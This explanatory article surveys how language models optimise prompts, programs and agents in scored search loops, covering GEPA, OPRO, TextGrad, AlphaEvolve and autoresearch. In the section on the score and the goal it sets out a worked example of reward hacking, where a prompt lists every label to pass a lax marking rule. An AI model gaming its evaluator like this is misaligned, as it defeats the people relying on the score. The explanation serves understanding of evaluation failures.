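# Optimising prompts, code and other text with language models: how it works and how it fails

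## What does it mean to optimise a text with a language model?

Optimising a text with a language model means improving it in a loop. The model writes a new version, a program or another model scores it, and the better versions become the material for further rewriting. The text can be anything that a computer can run or display and then score, such as an instruction to a chatbot, a piece of software, the code of an AI agent or the source of a drawing. Researchers worked on this for some years under separate names, such as prompt optimisation and evolutionary code search, before several groups pointed out that they were all using the same loop.

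Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort customer complaints into billing, delivery and faulty goods. Someone writes a one-line prompt ("Label this complaint billing, delivery or fault") and labels 20 old complaints by hand to test it. The prompt gets 13 of the 20 right. In most of the seven errors, a customer demands a refund because a parcel came late, and the model files the complaint under billing. A second language model receives the prompt, its score and the seven errors, with a request for a better prompt. It adds an instruction to choose delivery if the customer wants a refund for a late parcel. The new prompt gets 17 right, so it replaces the old one, and the next round starts from it.

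The prompt is the *artefact*, and each version of it is a *candidate*. The script that runs the 20 complaints and counts correct labels is the *evaluator*. The model that rewrites the prompt is the *proposer*, and the model that sorts the complaints is the *executor*; the same model can be both. The list of errors is *side information*, which is anything the evaluator reports besides the score. One run of one candidate on one complaint is a *rollout*, so a full test of a candidate here takes 20 rollouts.

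Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, a paper about a general tool for such searches, write the evaluator as a function of an artefact $x$ and an optional example $e$:

$$f(x,e) = (s(x,e),\ \iota(x,e))$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\iota$ the side information. For the complaints, $s$ is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Given $n$ examples, the search looks through the space of all possible strings for

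$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x,e_i)$$

The first prompt has an average of 0.65 and the second 0.85. Only $s$ appears in the quantity that the search maximises. The side information affects how quickly the proposer finds a better prompt, but isn't used to judge which prompt is better.

The shop cares about next month's complaints, not the 20 old ones. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the prompt optimiser of that name, builds this into its objective, which is to maximise the *expected* score over the whole distribution of tasks using at most $B$ rollouts. Nobody can compute that expectation, so the search uses an average over the available examples instead. Much of what goes wrong in this field comes from the difference between that average and the true expectation.

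### One problem, a batch of problems, or cases not yet seen

How much the difference matters depends on what the artefact is for, and *optimize_anything* distinguishes three settings.

Single-task search tries to solve one hard problem, with no set of examples. In the paper, the problem is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The artefact is a packing algorithm, and the evaluator runs it, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The packing only has to solve this problem and need not generalise to others.

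Multi-task search optimises for a batch of related problems together. Agrawal and colleagues used 31 operations from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, each of which needed its own fast program for a graphics chip. A trick for reading memory efficiently in one program often works in another, so the search keeps a shared pool of candidates. The paper's formula averages the score over the batch, as if a single artefact had to serve every problem, but the system it describes picks the best candidate for each problem at the end, so $n$ problems yield $n$ specialised artefacts. The problems have to be related. When the team jointly optimised circle packings for eleven different numbers of circles, the score on the packing problem fell from 2.6360 to 2.5973, because the best arrangement for one number has little to do with the best for another.

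The complaints prompt belongs to the remaining setting, which the paper calls generalisation, where one artefact must work on cases that the search did not use. Policies for scheduling cloud computers and agents that solve puzzles also belong here. In this setting, a high score on the known cases is only evidence that the artefact will work on new ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the search used the known cases.

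### How this differs from training a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and on the text it receives. Training changes the weights, usually by following a gradient, which gives how fast the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. Text optimisation does not change the weights. In the GEPA paper's notation, a system has prompts $\Pi$ and weights $\Theta$. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, adjusts $\Theta$, while GEPA adjusts only $\Pi$.

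Optimising text this way works even on models that a company offers only through a paid interface, without access to the weights, and it produces text that people can read. It can also need fewer rollouts, or attempts at a task, than reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, while GEPA scored 6% higher on average with up to 35 times fewer. One reason they give is that reinforcement learning reduces each rollout to a single number, whereas a proposer can read the full record, including error messages.

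The drawback is that text has no gradient. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) points out that a slight change to a weight makes a slight change in behaviour, but edits to code are discrete, and a small one often changes what the program does completely. Prompts can be nearly as sensitive. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three instructions on school mathematics problems with PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines the two, gave 49.4%. When small edits can change the score this much, one candidate's score is a poor guide to the scores of similar texts.

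The search is still feasible because the proposer starts with a great deal of knowledge about text and code. Lehman and colleagues showed this with a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it and asked for a complete repair in a single step. Random mutation, the standard method in the older field of genetic programming, became exponentially less likely to succeed with each extra bug, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 attempts. A small language model trained on programmers' recorded edits could fix all five at once. Its edits resembled changes a person might make, so they produced working programs far more often.

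Side information helps the proposer see where to apply that knowledge. *optimize_anything* calls it the "analogue of the gradient" for text, which is helpful but only partly accurate. A gradient follows mathematically from the function, and a small enough step along it will improve the result. An error message records what broke, but the proposer has to guess the remedy and may guess wrong.

Language models do less well when the thing to optimise is itself a set of numbers. Yang and colleagues had models propose routes for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, every model found the best route every time. With 50, GPT-4's routes were 11% too long on average and those of the weaker models were more than twice the optimal length, while a simple textbook heuristic came within 9.8% of the optimum. These models date from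 2023, but the limits are still being studied. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes them to two separate causes, a failure to grasp the structure of the problem and errors in carrying out the steps. Much recent work avoids the difficulty by optimising a program instead. In *optimize_anything*, for example, the language model wrote a circle-packing algorithm that uses conventional numerical optimisers for the arithmetic.

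### Training, validation and held-out cases

When an artefact has to work on new cases, developers usually divide the examples into three sets. The proposer receives the *training* cases and the errors made on them. The search scores candidates on the *validation* cases, which the proposer does not receive, and keeps the best ones. The *held-out test* cases are not used until the search is over.

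A third set is needed even though the proposer never saw the second, because picking a winner by its score on the second set also uses that data. Suppose 50 rewrites of the complaints prompt are equally good, and each would sort 70% of future complaints correctly. Each gets a score on 20 complaints, and luck spreads the scores out. If the scores vary independently, the chance that at least one rewrite gets 18 or more right is about 84%. The search would then return a rewrite that scored at least 90% but would still sort only about 70% of next month's complaints correctly. This is called *overfitting*. The artefact fits the cases used in the search, and some or all of the gain disappears on new ones.

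GEPA divides its examples into one part for feedback and another for selection, and returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection part. Because that average is used to choose the candidate, it tends to overstate performance on new examples, and the paper reports separate test scores. *optimize_anything* describes its validation set as measuring generalisation to unseen examples, although its formula maximises the validation score. Its experiments also include separate tests. An agent for the ARC-AGI visual puzzles scored 93.5% in validation and 89.5% on the test. A prompt for competition mathematics rose from 57.78% in validation to 60.00% on the test, so chance can hide the usual drop in a single experiment.

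Yang and colleagues did not use a validation set by default, and found that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm if every candidate overfits to a similar degree, because the best candidate in training is then still the best on the test. This is a reasonable argument for using training scores to choose a prompt, but the training score still isn't a reliable measure of how good that prompt is.

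### When the evaluator is a model too

A script can count correct labels but can't measure the quality of a drawing or the tact of a reply, so the evaluator for such work is often an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades the output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) established the idea and named two advantages. Judges scale to large numbers of outputs, and they can explain their verdicts, which the proposer can then read in an optimisation loop. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on the 2023 paper's chat benchmark, about as often as people agreed with each other, but adds that this doesn't establish reliability in other domains or at other levels of risk.

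The 2023 study had already found that most judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that all of them could be fooled by answers padded with repetition, though GPT-4 resisted better than the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the effect of position at 5–15%, of length at 10–20%, and of a judge's preference for its own model family at 10–25%. These biases are hard to correct for. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the preference for length differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one company's judge may not suit another's. Most of the evidence also concerns fluent prose. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) looks at judges of AI agents' calls to software tools, where the verdict has to depend on whether the call has the right structure and the quality of the writing is irrelevant.

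A modest bias in the judge matters more in a search than in a single comparison. If the judge scores long answers higher, longer candidates will tend to win each round, and a hundred rounds can make the text much longer. One precaution is to have people evaluate the final result. In *optimize_anything*, a vision model graded drawings one aspect at a time, and five human evaluators then compared the results with unoptimised drawings. They preferred the optimised drawings for every subject.

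### The score and the goal

The search therefore maximises a *proxy score*, which only approximates the *true objective* of the people running it. The shop wants complaints to reach someone who can settle them, but its evaluator checks whether 20 labels match.

Suppose the evaluator marks an answer correct whenever the right label appears anywhere in it. A candidate prompt that instructs the executor to name all three categories every time will then score 20 out of 20 without sorting any complaints. This is *reward hacking*, in which the proxy score rises in a way that does not serve the true objective, or harms it. A held-out test would expose a prompt that had merely memorised the 20 complaints, but this prompt would get full marks on new complaints too, because the fault is in the marking rule.

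People struggle to write down what they want even in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for optimising code. The experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the search headed towards valid solutions. They discovered many of the requirements only after a candidate had broken them.

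### Where the idea came from

For decades, genetic programming had evolved programs through random changes, mostly in restricted languages where those changes were less likely to break a program. In June 2022, *Evolution through Large Models* used a language model to make the changes instead. The model received a program and a short note like those programmers attach to their edits, such as "Small change to make_walker function". From one mediocre hand-written example, the system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that describe walking robots.

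Within months, researchers were optimising prompts too. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) treated an instruction as a program to search for. Their system, APE, gave a model a few inputs and outputs, prompted it to suggest instructions that might have produced them, and scored the suggestions. The highest-scoring instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one test suite. Repeatedly rewriting the instructions added so little that APE doesn't do it by default.

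A year later Yang and colleagues got a different answer with OPRO, which shows the proposer its earlier prompts and their scores, from worst to best. When they asked for 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the mathematics test. After a few rounds in which the proposer saw the scores, it produced a prompt that scored 76.3%. The best prompt they found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%.

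In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to apply the loop to open problems in mathematics. They chose problems that are "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve", so that a reliable evaluator could reject the model's many mistakes. After about a million samples, the search had found, among other things, a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, larger than any known before. FunSearch evolved one short function at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced as its successor, could evolve entire codebases.

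By then the two lines of work were converging. GEPA was built for prompts, but its paper also tests it on code. In 2026 Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, in the conference abstract *optimize anything*, called the division between prompt search, code search and agent search artificial, since each improves a text under a scoring function. The proposer was also changing. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia describe AVO, an NVIDIA system from March 2026 in which the proposer is a whole coding agent that can test and repair an edit before submitting it. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) also removes the external program that managed the search, so that one agent runs it for prompts, programs and machine-learning workflows. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), an off-the-shelf coding agent reads a fixed collection of past rollouts and writes the improved prompt in a single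 pass, without a loop, for about $1.60.

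## How does the search work, step by step?

Systems for optimising text differ in which candidate they rewrite next, what they show the proposer and how much they test a rewrite before adding it to the candidate pool. GEPA is a good first example because its algorithm fits on half a page and *optimize_anything* uses it as the default engine for prompts, code, agents and drawings.

### GEPA's loop

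GEPA starts from a working prompt, a set of tasks, an evaluator and a budget of rollouts. It splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, runs the starting prompt on every validation task and records each score separately. The loop that Agrawal and colleagues describe then goes like this:

1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidates. At first the pool holds only the starting prompt.
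2. Run the parent on a few random tasks from the feedback set (two or three in *optimize_anything*).
3. Show the proposer the parent's prompt and the record of those runs: the inputs, the executor's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
4. Have the proposer work out which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures, and write a new version.
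5. Run the new version on the same few tasks.
6. If its average on those tasks is no higher than the parent's, discard it and go back to step 1.
7. If the average is higher, add the new version to the pool and score it on every validation task.
8. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the highest average over the validation tasks.

When a system has several prompts, GEPA rewrites one per round, taking them in turn. One system in the paper answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The optimised prompt states that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for whatever is missing. It includes an example: if the first search found the population of a small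 parish and the question is about the wider region, the second should look for the region. The proposer can write advice this specific because in step 3 it reads what went wrong.

Steps 5 and 6 are a quick filter. Both versions run on the same tasks, so a rewrite can't score higher just because its tasks were easier, but two or three tasks are still very little evidence. If every run succeeds with probability 0.7 whichever prompt it uses, a rewrite will still outscore its parent over three tasks about a third of the time. Many useless rewrites therefore get through, and the scores from step 7 determine whether GEPA ever uses them again.

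### Why the parent isn't always the best candidate

The obvious rule for step 1 is to take the candidate with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues tried this and found that the search stalled. It found one good rewrite early, spent round after round trying to refine it, and ran out of budget without trying anything else. GEPA looks at the validation tasks one by one instead. Take three candidates and four tasks:

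| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.675 |

A greedy search picks B every time and never returns to A, which has by far the lowest average. Yet A's prompt must contain something useful for task 1 that B's lacks.

GEPA finds the top scorer on each task: A on task 1, B on tasks 2 and 4, and C on task 3. It then draws the parent at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each candidate leads. If $f(x)$ is that number for candidate $x$,

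$$P(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_{y} f(y)}$$

which gives A a probability of 1/4, B 1/2 and C 1/4. B still gets the most attention, but A's strength on task 1 survives. When A's turn comes, the proposer may be able to fix its weaknesses without losing that strength. A prompt that combined the best of all three would average 0.85.

Step 8 still chooses by average score, so GEPA would return B if the budget ran out now. Keeping A helps only if one of its descendants performs well overall. That seems to happen often enough to be useful, since the frontier rule improved scores about twice as much as the greedy rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B.

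This frontier is narrower than the standard Pareto frontier. A candidate D with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 would be on the standard frontier, because none of A, B and C matches it on every task. Its average of 0.625 is also well above A's. But D leads no task, so GEPA would never choose it. The rule favours candidates that are best on at least one task over those that come a close second on several.

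If the evaluator only marks answers right or wrong, as with the shop's complaints, dozens of candidates can tie for the top score on an easy case. GEPA therefore first removes any candidate if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. For example, it removes a prompt that sorts only complaints 1 to 12 correctly once another prompt correctly sorts those twelve and a thirteenth.

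GEPA can also combine candidates, with an optional step called merge. If one line of descent has improved the first prompt in a system and another line has improved the second, merge puts the better version of each into a single candidate. Merge helped on average with GPT-4.1 Mini and hurt with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to using the same settings for both models, since merging should help only after the two lines have diverged enough.

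Frontier sampling doesn't work as it stands on a problem with only one task, such as circle packing. With a single score, the frontier contains only the best candidate, so the search becomes greedy. *optimize_anything* avoids this by letting the evaluator return several sub-scores and treating each one as a task.

### What a GEPA run costs

GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation. If each round uses three feedback tasks and there are 100 validation tasks, a rejected rewrite takes six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the new version, while an accepted one takes 106. If GEPA accepts ten rewrites out of thirty, it uses 180 rollouts on examples for the proposer and 1,000 on deciding which candidates to keep.

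The real figures in the GEPA paper are similarly lopsided. With Qwen3 8B, total budgets ran from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, but reaching the best prompt took only 79 to 737 rollouts on the feedback tasks. The paper suggests validating on fewer tasks, or on a changing subset, which would save money but make the choice of parents and of the final winner noisier. The GEPA project's README advertises 100 to 500 evaluations, fewer than any full budget in the paper. That range is closer to what GEPA needed to match reinforcement learning's best validation score, which was between 243 and 402 rollouts on four of the six benchmarks and over 1,100 on the other two.

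The proposer runs much less often than the executor, so people can afford a stronger model for it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the executor and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as proposers. In *optimize_anything*, whole searches cost between $1 and $144.70, mostly for the evaluator. The system reduces this cost by repairing malformed code before scoring it and by storing results so that it never scores the same text twice.

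### OPRO: a list of past attempts

OPRO generates new instructions without a parent. In each round, the proposer receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, three sample problems, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. Yang and colleagues send this request eight times per round, so the list gains up to eight new entries and loses its weakest. The proposer normally receives no record of the executor's mistakes, so it has to infer from the scores what makes an instruction good.

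Three things push the search towards new ideas: the request for something different, the eight separate attempts, and a fairly high temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's output varies between attempts). The list has the opposite effect, because when a much better instruction turns up, the proposer starts writing variations on it. These gradually displace everything else on the list, until the proposer is reading 20 versions of the same idea. Yang and colleagues use this process to explain why accuracy leaps a few rounds after such a discovery. OPRO can still get stuck, as it did on the longer travelling salesman routes.

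OPRO needs many rollouts because it runs every new instruction on the whole training sample. For the school mathematics problems, that sample was 3.5% of 7,473 examples, or about 261. At eight instructions a round, the default 200 rounds produce 1,600 instructions and up to roughly 418,000 rollouts, far more than any GEPA run above. Most of those rollouts lead to very little improvement. In one search, "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6, and the best instruction, at 80.2%, only came in round 107.

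### TextGrad: criticism passed backwards

When a system makes several model calls in a row, an early step may cause a bad final result. Neural networks have the same problem, and training solves it with backpropagation, which works back from the final error through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) works back through a system's steps in a similar way, using written criticism.

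Their simplest example has a prompt, an answer that a model gives using that prompt, and an evaluation of the answer by another model call. To improve the prompt, TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change in light of the evaluation. It then shows a model the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and asks how the *prompt* should change. A last call rewrites the prompt accordingly. For a longer chain, the middle step repeats once for each link. The general rule for a piece of text $v$ is

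$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \text{successors of } v} \nabla_f\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the final evaluation, each $w$ is a later text that the system produced using $v$, and $\nabla_f$ is usually a request to a model: given this criticism of $w$, explain how to improve $v$. The notation comes from calculus, but nobody differentiates anything. Each "gradient" is a paragraph of advice, and the union sign means that TextGrad collects the advice from every place where $v$ was used.

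For a system with $n$ links, TextGrad needs up to $n$ extra model calls per round for the criticism, on top of running the system and rewriting the text. GEPA needs fewer, because its proposer reads the record of the whole run and identifies which links caused the failure in one step. This relies heavily on the proposer, though, and TextGrad's smaller questions may be easier to answer when the chain is long.

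TextGrad does less than GEPA to avoid getting stuck. It works on one version of the text at a time and keeps no pool of alternatives. An option called momentum shows the rewriting model earlier versions, which could help it detect when it is repeating earlier changes. Agrawal and colleagues group TextGrad's selection method with greedy searches that always build on the highest-scoring version.

### AlphaEvolve: a database of programs

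Programs can be much longer than prompts, and most of the code in a large program should stay as it is. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person supplies a complete program, however crude, and uses special comments to mark the blocks that the search may change. In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, plus a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and outputs. The proposer usually answers with a *diff*, which consists of an exact passage from the current program and the text that should replace it. AlphaEvolve applies the diff, scores the new program and stores it. For very short code, it can request a full rewrite instead.

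According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the proposer sees only the editable block of the program by default, which saves tokens. Google recommends showing it the whole program for complex structural changes. It also advises keeping any background documents under 200,000 tokens, because longer ones make the proposed edits worse.

The database is AlphaEvolve's main protection against getting stuck, and it draws on two older methods. In MAP-Elites, the search sorts programs into bins by some feature and keeps the best in each bin. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. A short program then only has to beat other short programs to survive. In the other method, the search divides programs into *islands*, separate populations that develop mostly on their own, so that an early success on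 one can't take over the rest. Pareto sampling has a similar purpose, but GEPA uses it to keep prompts that do best on a particular case, whereas bins and islands keep programs that differ from the others.

For mathematical constructions, Novikov and colleagues often have AlphaEvolve improve a program that *searches* for the construction. Each new program starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that succeed early tend to be good at making large gains from a poor start, while later ones are good at fine-tuning, so no single search method has to do both.

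Evaluating a program can take a lot of computing, since the evaluator may have to train a model or run a long calculation. AlphaEvolve therefore starts each new program on small, easy tests, and only those that do well move on to harder ones. It usually needs only thousands of candidates, where FunSearch needed millions, so it can spend around 100 hours of computing on each one, spread over many machines. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed a large number of ideas quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposed better ones.

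### ShinkaEvolve: turning away near-copies

A proposer often produces a program almost identical to one that the search has already scored. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which also uses islands, diffs and a database, tries to catch these near-copies before paying to run them. It turns the editable code of each new program into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95 (1 would mean that the two lists point in exactly the same direction), a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if not. The check saves money when an evaluation costs more than an embedding and an occasional extra model call, but with a very fast evaluator it could easily cost more than it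 saves.

Lange and colleagues also offer several rules for choosing parents. One ranks the programs by score and gives the program at rank $r$ a probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ every program is equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the rule approaches greedy search. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule would pick B 55% of the time, C 27% and A 18%, using the averages in the table above.

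Another rule also counts how many children a program has already had. Its weight for program $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda (F_i - m)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

where $F_i$ is the score, $m$ the median score, $N_i$ the number of children and $\lambda$ a setting for how strongly the score should count. With $\lambda = 10$ and no children yet, B, C and A have chances of 49%, 43% and 8%. After B has had four children, the chances become 16%, 71% and 13%. A program that has had many tries without a breakthrough gradually gives way to others. But these rules only use the overall score, so A gets its turns as a weak candidate that has had few tries. Nothing in the formula registers that it is the best one at task 1.

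ShinkaEvolve chooses its proposer in a similar way. It treats the choice of model as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines while playing them, and sends more requests to models that have produced improvements. The reward is $e^{g}-1$, where $g$ is the gain over the parent or the starting program, whichever scored higher, and a loss counts as zero. A gain of 1 gives a reward of 1.72, while a gain of 0.1 gives only 0.105, which favours models that sometimes produce large gains. *MadEvolve* (2026), a system for improving algorithms in cosmology, adopted the same approach after finding that it worked better than giving each model a fixed share of requests. Light models were often good enough early on, but code that the search had already improved a lot needed stronger ones.

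At regular intervals, a model also summarises which strategies have worked and adds its advice to the proposer's instructions. Lange and colleagues report that the full system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing using only 150 candidates.

Other systems save evaluations by screening candidates first. Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* describes a tool that reruns a new version only on the failures that the proposer saw, and drops it if it improves on none of them. The company says this often cut time and cost more than tenfold. GEPA's filter is a bit stricter, since a rewrite that fixes one case and breaks two others can pass Imbue's check and fail GEPA's. SIFT, a system covered in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), has an LLM judge rank candidates before any of them run. The survey notes that the value of such screening depends on which candidates it rejects,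 and screening can easily reject an odd-looking idea that would have worked.

### Autoresearch: keep or discard

All of this machinery is optional. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a search with no population, islands or formula for choosing parents. A coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, and only three files matter. The first holds the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent must not change. The second holds the model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third contains instructions in plain English and is the only one the human edits.

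The agent makes a change, saves it in the version-control program Git, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads the score, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise it resets the code to the last version it kept. *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a lesson on the system, adds that every result goes into a log, and that after a crash the agent either tries to fix the problem or records the failure and moves on.

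With the five-minute limit, one graphics card can run a predictable number of experiments, about 12 an hour or 100 overnight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the limit also keeps any single failure from using up much of the budget. However, the search finds the best model for five minutes of training on that machine, so it would discard a change that only helps in longer training.

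This search is purely greedy, and only the agent's own ideas, helped by the log, can keep it from getting stuck. If an improvement needs two changes and the first makes the score worse on its own, the loop will undo the first before the agent can try the second, unless the agent makes both at once. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) used the same keep-or-revert rule and concluded that it forces hill-climbing and affects which hypotheses the agent proposes next. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) followed the edits in a version of Karpathy's loop and found that they were varied for roughly the first 60 experiments. In one run, the agent changed an optimiser setting in experiment 14, the normalisation layers in experiment 27, the data handling in experiment 39 and the regularisation in experiment 51. Later edits covered a narrower range.

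Running experiments in parallel makes the loop faster. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), several candidates start from the current best version and train at the same time, each in its own copy of the code. The search waits for all of them to finish before it updates the best version and begins the next round. This lets it try more directions per round, but each round still starts from a single version.

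### When the proposer is a coding agent

A coding agent can test its new text before submitting it, which the proposer in GEPA or OPRO can't do. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) used such an agent in an AlphaEvolve-style search for calculations in particle physics, with separate archives, a novelty filter and varied prompts to keep the candidates diverse. The agent tested its edits on local checks it could see before submitting them to the official evaluator, so most submissions passed. The searches produced 115 candidates for $112.49 and took 8.15 hours of agent time, or about a dollar and four minutes each. This approach shifts time and money from the evaluator to the proposer, which makes sense when the official evaluation is slow or expensive.

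Agents also change what a search can pass from parent to child. In *AgentGA* (2026), the search chooses the task description and the archived work of one or more parents that a new agent starts with. The agent then works on its own until it has a solution, which the search never edits directly. Each child begins a fresh session, so it can use its parents' files without inheriting their long conversations and any fixed ideas that built up in them.

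*A-Train* (2026) argues that human rules about how to search can restrict what an agent tries and limit the gains. Its system, which speeds up the training of machine-learning models, drops most of these rules. It gives one agent a goal and feedback and lets it choose each next step. As in autoresearch, an accepted version becomes the parent of the next, but the system also keeps rejected changes and the reasons they were rejected. This allowed the agent to go back to a rejected rewrite of a decoder, correct the order in which it returned the samples, and get it accepted. In a plain keep-or-discard loop, the agent would have had to start the rewrite from scratch.

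## What has been optimised this way, and with what results?

Agrawal and colleagues ran an unusually wide range of targets through one system. The table gives their main results in *optimize_anything*.

| Target | What the evaluator measured | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition | Correct answers from GPT-4.1 mini | 46.67% | 60.00% |
| Written advice for working on one code repository | Tasks that a coding agent resolved | 79.3% with Haiku 4.5, 94.8% with Sonnet 4.5 | 98.3% and 100% |
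| Agent for ARC-AGI puzzles | Puzzles solved using Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% with a 10-line agent | 89.5% with over 300 lines |
| Routing data between clouds | Cost of the transfer | Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm | 40.2% cheaper |
| Programs for 31 operations on a graphics chip | Correct output and running time | PyTorch | 87% match or beat it, 25% are at least 20% faster |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Sum of the radii | AlphaEvolve's published packing | 2.63598, higher by a very small margin |
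| Drawing of a pelican on a bicycle | Ratings from a vision model | 0.330 for a first attempt | 0.726 |

The baselines vary widely in strength. A 10-line agent is easy to beat, but PyTorch is harder because programmers have been speeding it up for years. The agent's gain of 57 percentage points therefore isn't necessarily more impressive than the tiny gain in circle packing.

### Prompts and written advice

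The team optimised the AIME prompt on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The prompt for GPT-4.1 mini started as one generic sentence of instructions and ended as six rules. The rules are to restate the problem, define variables before using them, justify each step, return to the last correct point after a dead end, prefer exact methods to approximations, and put the answer alone on the final line.

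These rules are advice on how to work and contain no mathematics apart from the names of a few theorems. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to four more correct answers. MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, reached 51.33% on the same test. Part of the improvement could come from the last rule, because the evaluator has to find the answer before marking it, and an answer on its own line is easier to find.

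The written advice, which the paper calls a *skill*, is a file that a coding agent reads before working on a particular codebase. Agrawal and colleagues optimised one for Bleve, a search library written in Go. With it, the agent resolved more tasks and finished them in 47% less time. The advice is to run the tests early, narrow them down to a single failing test, start from the project's own code when reading a crash report, and change one behaviour at a time. Most of this would suit any Go project, and perhaps any model, which may be why advice optimised with one model also helped another.

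The percentages are consistent with a test of 58 tasks. If so, Haiku 4.5 went from resolving 46 tasks to 57, and Sonnet 4.5 from 55 to 58. Sonnet had very little room to improve. The paper's summary table gives a gain of 20.7 points, which apparently comes from subtracting Haiku's starting score from Sonnet's final one. The experiment covers only one repository, so it's hard to know how much such advice would help in others.

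### Agents

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The starting agent sent the puzzle to Gemini 3 Flash once and returned its answer.

The search could change all the code and prompts around the model, and it produced an agent with four stages. The agent looks for a rule, then writes a program that applies the rule and runs it on the example pairs. If the program gets them wrong, the agent has up to two attempts to repair it. If those fail, it asks the model for the answer directly. This design suits the puzzles because the examples come with their answers, so the agent can test a rule before relying on it.

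But the final agent can call the model several times per puzzle, while the original called it once. The 57-point gain therefore comes from both a better design and more computation. The search cost $144.70, of which only 70 cents went to the proposer.

Earlier systems that searched over agent designs include ADAS ("Automated Design of Agentic Systems", 2024) and AFlow, which Agrawal and colleagues regard as special cases of their own method. The ARC-AGI search improved the puzzle-solving agent but not the proposer. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) instead has a coding agent edit its own code, so an improvement to the agent may also help it make the next one. *EvoDuet* (2026) groups it with Hyperagents and Meta-Harness, two 2026 systems that also optimise the code of agents or their harnesses. It also lists ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which combine text optimisation with training by using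 reinforcement learning to change a model's weights while the search runs.

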